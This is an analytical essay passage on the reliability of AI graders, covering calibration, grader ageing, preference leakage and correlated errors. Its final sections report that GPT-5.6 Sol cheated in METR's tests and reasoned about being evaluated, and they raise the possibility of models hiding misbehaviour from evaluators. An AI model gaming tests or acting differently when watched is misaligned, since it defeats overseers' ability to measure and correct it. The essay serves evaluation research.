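*DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting the calibration to each case, a method it calls distance-aware reference-anchored calibration. The method uses a pool of cases that people have already judged. For each new case, a program calculates how far the case's instruction is from each instruction in the pool, in both meaning and logical structure. It adds the five nearest cases and their human verdicts to the grading prompt, and the grader then judges the new case.

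The researchers tested this on choices between two answers, with 50 cases and three runs per method. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human verdict.

| Examples in the grading prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| The most typical in the pool | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| A varied set, the same for every case | 64.7% | 80.7% |
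| Nearest to each case (DA-RAC) | 91.3% | 84.7% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the choice of examples made a very large difference, and random examples were worse than none. With GPT-5.1, random examples did no harm, and DA-RAC's 4-point advantage over a fixed varied set could be due to chance (p = 0.149).

The test has a serious flaw, which the paper partly discloses. The correct verdict was always the same one, labelled 0, so a program that always answered 0 would have scored 100%. The examples in the prompts also had that verdict, so a grader could have gained accuracy by copying it. Copying may explain some of the improvement, but not all of it, because the fixed examples had the same verdict and didn't help GPT-4o-mini.

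The choice of distance matters more when a calibration is carried over to a new chatbot. Wu and colleagues compare only the instructions, not the answers, to keep information about the correct verdict from affecting the choice of examples. The same request therefore leads to the same five examples, however differently two chatbots answer it. The experiment tests how well a grader works on new requests, but provides little evidence about how well it works on new chatbots.

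The method also flags a case for human review when its neighbours in the pool are a mix of easy and hard cases. This flag could work like the valid range on a calibration certificate, applied to single answers. But the grader was right on 92% of the 50 flagged cases, about as often as in the main test, so the flag doesn't seem to have picked out the grader's mistakes.

### Frozen graders go out of date

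A grader can also become less suitable while its weights stay the same, because the systems it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using competition mathematics problems with known answers. They split the models that wrote the responses into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%.

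Each grader picked the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. A choice counted only if the grader made it with the answers in both orders, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers trained three graders on the weaker models' answers, using three training methods for each, then tested them on both groups' answers to unseen problems. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

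| Grader | Change from weaker to stronger models' answers, no special training | The same change after training on weaker models' answers | Gain on stronger models' answers from training on them instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −3.2 to −5.5 | 0.3 to 7.0 |
| Ministral 8B | −4.7 | −1.6 to −4.0 | 2.0 to 7.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −2.7 | −0.9 to −6.2 | 1.1 to 5.9 |

Every trained grader did worse on the stronger models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such graders are not "future-proof". But the graders without special training lost an average of 3.5 points, almost as much as the trained graders' 3.6, so most of the loss probably comes from the answers. Wrong answers from a better model are presumably more convincing, which would make them harder for any grader to spot.

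Training on newer answers still helped in every case. The paper says the gain from one training method grew with the size of the grader, from 4.3 points to 7.6, but its table gives 4.3 and 4.4. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depends more on knowledge, all the losses were below 2 points. A grader for one subject may therefore stay usable for much longer than a grader for another.

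After training on the stronger models' answers, the largest grader was also up to 10 points less accurate on new mathematics problems than on new answers to problems from its training. An evaluator who calibrates a grader on questions it has already seen will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

An anchor set of old answers can't reveal this kind of ageing, because a frozen grader will give those answers much the same labels in ten years. It will pass every check while it misses more and more of what the latest chatbots get wrong. The evaluator has to add newly labelled answers from recent systems, and recalibrate when a new system arrives. A yearly interval like the thermometer's could be far too long or needlessly short.

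Medical laboratories face a similar problem when a virus mutates until the reagents in a test no longer bind to it properly, even though the reagents have not deteriorated. The laboratory changes the test, and an evaluator can change the grader, but new results are then no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. In the experiment, switching to a grader trained on newer answers changed accuracy on the older ones by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. The evaluator can keep both graders for a while and have them grade the same answers, using the old one for comparisons with past results and the new one for claims about current systems.

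### No theory of the instrument

A platinum thermometer works because the resistance of platinum rises with temperature in a known way. Its maker can therefore predict what else will disturb the reading, such as strain in the wire or heat from the measuring current. Nobody understands a learned grader this well, so evaluators mostly find out what disturbs it by testing it.

The factors that disturb a learned grader can be hard to anticipate. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models check 49 labelled cases against rules such as the EU's AI Act, using a list of yes-or-no questions. Changing only the order of the questions lowered a grader's agreement with the labels by up to 25 percentage points, even though the answers being graded stayed the same. The effect differed between graders, and it may not generalize beyond such a small corpus and such small models.

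Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than unknown disturbances. Training rewards a model for predicting well, but many different rules can predict equally well, and the one a model learns depends on its data and design. She proposes a further requirement, *measurement stability*, under which a model retrained in an equally legitimate way should give the same reading for the same object, wherever the quantity keeps its meaning.

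Her case study used public air-quality records. Two simple linear models estimated temperature from other sensors. Both used humidity readings, and each also used some chemical sensors the other didn't. She fitted the models on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, after a gap.

The two models had similar average errors in both periods. Their stated uncertainties were about equally realistic, and adding random noise to the inputs harmed them to a similar degree. By these standards the models were interchangeable, but the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure does not yield a well-defined measurement, and that declaring one model right and the other wrong would not fix this.

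That claim is too strong for temperature. If two thermometers disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, a laboratory calibrates both against a better one and corrects their readings. The case study compares the models without this calibration. We should also expect some disagreement of this kind, because a fitted linear model tends to read too high on cold days and too low on hot ones, by an amount that depends on its sensors.

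The argument is stronger for graders, although the paper tests none. Evaluators have no instrument that measures harmfulness, only labels that people gave to a limited set of answers. Two graders can agree with those labels equally often and still grade other answers differently. There was a hint of this in the Brazilian essay results, where the two versions of Claude Sonnet tracked human scores about equally well but differed by 133 points.

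Methods from metrology can deal with part of this problem. Theory doesn't predict every interference in a blood test, so the makers add suspected substances, such as common drugs, to samples and check whether the result changes. Evaluators can similarly make an answer longer or change its layout, while keeping its content, and check whether the grade changes. However, there are many more possible interferences to test for in text than in blood, and a new kind of chatbot can introduce others.

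Žliobaitė recommends training several models and treating disagreement between them as information about the measurement. An evaluator who rents a grader can't retrain it, but can compare it with graders from other developers. When the graders disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because they may have learned the same mistake.

### Graders related to the systems they grade

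Developers often train a new model on answers that an existing model wrote. If an evaluator then uses the existing model as the grader, the new model may score well because its answers resemble the grader's own. Li and colleagues call this *preference leakage*.

To measure leakage, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models, the "teachers", graded the resulting "students" against each other. For each pair of students, the leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both students' teachers. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over the two students. If each student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that students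 win, on average, about 62% of comparisons when their own teacher is the grader and 38% when the other teacher is.

The researchers varied how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the training answers. These scores are for Mistral student models graded by GPT and Gemini models.

| Relation of the grader to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
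| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, where the scores were −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen ones. Perhaps neither teacher favoured its student, but the score compares the graders with each other and not with people, so two graders with the same bias would also score close to zero.

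The graders mostly did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their origin. In a further test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

When a grader does poorly on a related model's answers, their common origin doesn't always explain it. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 4 had a J of only 0.18 when grading answers by Gemma 3, an older model in the same family, compared with 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5. But Mistral Large, which belongs to another family, had the same trouble with Gemma 3's answers.

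Choosing an unrelated grader does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, but also if they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

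Shared errors limit what a panel of graders can achieve. If five graders each erred independently on 10% of answers, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Suppose instead that 5% of answers fool all five graders and that their remaining mistakes are independent. Each grader is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding graders that are fooled by the same answers would not bring this below 5%, and the panel would be unanimously wrong on those answers.

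Metrology can handle shared errors, such as those between two objects weighed on one balance, or between an instrument and an object made of the same material. In a warm room, a steel tape expands along with a steel rod, so the reading stays the same although the rod has become longer. The reading still gives the rod's length at 20 °C, but it could mislead someone checking whether the rod fits a gap today. A metrologist can calculate the effect from the expansion of steel, but an evaluator rarely knows what data a grader and a chatbot have in common, because developers seldom publish it.

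An evaluator can still use human labels to measure how much a grader favours related models. Li and colleagues collected human-judged comparisons that included answers from students of GPT-4, then tried several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias as a grader. They measured bias as the difference between the rate of errors favouring the students and the rate of errors against them. It started at 17.8. Changing the grading prompt left it at 18.3 and paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7, although rewriting had helped in the other test. Calibrating the grader's output with a separate human-labelled set reduced it to 7.3, removing more than half of the bias. The labelled answers have to come from the related system, because answers from unrelated systems would not contain the bias.

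### Systems that respond to the test

AI developers can use a grader's scores to decide which answers to keep and which behaviour to train. The system then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including answers the grader overrates. A refrigerator's temperature, by contrast, does not depend on what the inspector hopes to find.

A grader that shows no bias in an ordinary calibration can still overrate answers selected for their high scores. Suppose that a chatbot's answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that the grader's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to quality. On randomly chosen answers, the errors average zero, so the grader appears unbiased. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 above the average answer's, but the true quality will be only about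 1.8 above. The other half of the difference is error, so the grader overrates the selected answer by about 1.8, even though the grader hasn't changed and its reference results are all still correct.

Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the evaluation grader out of training, and evaluators can calibrate it on answers that have gone through the selection. The separation is imperfect if the training and evaluation graders make the same mistakes.

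A system can also get a good score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking a task's rules to get a better result. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same kind of harness. The estimate depends on how METR treats the attempts in which Sol cheated.

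| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

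METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed the task honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the two higher estimates would be unreliable even for a model that never cheated.

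Part of this is the familiar problem of an incompletely defined measurand. Each rule defines a different quantity, as the two harnesses did for GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores. METR helped its readers by publishing all three results, because a developer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do needs a different figure from one who wants to know what it might achieve by any means. METR believes the share of cheating also depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, not just on the model.

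Because its main instrument was unusable, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also reviewed and approved the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed no conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

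The harder problem is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR observed that Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Physical instruments also disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools the liquid it is put into, and a voltmeter draws a little current from the circuit. These effects follow fixed laws, so a metrologist can calculate them or reduce them with a better instrument. A better test of an AI system doesn't necessarily have a smaller effect, because the effect depends on whether the system recognises the test and what it has learned to do then.

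The closest precedents come from outside metrology, from tests where someone has an interest in the result. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them. The laboratories' analysers were accurate, so recalibrating them would not have helped. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. Evaluators can similarly compare an AI system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, where monitoring allows it. Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it, but in an AI system it could arise during training without anyone intending it.

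METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents while using the model internally, which suggests that it would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a pre-release evaluation can't distinguish between the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
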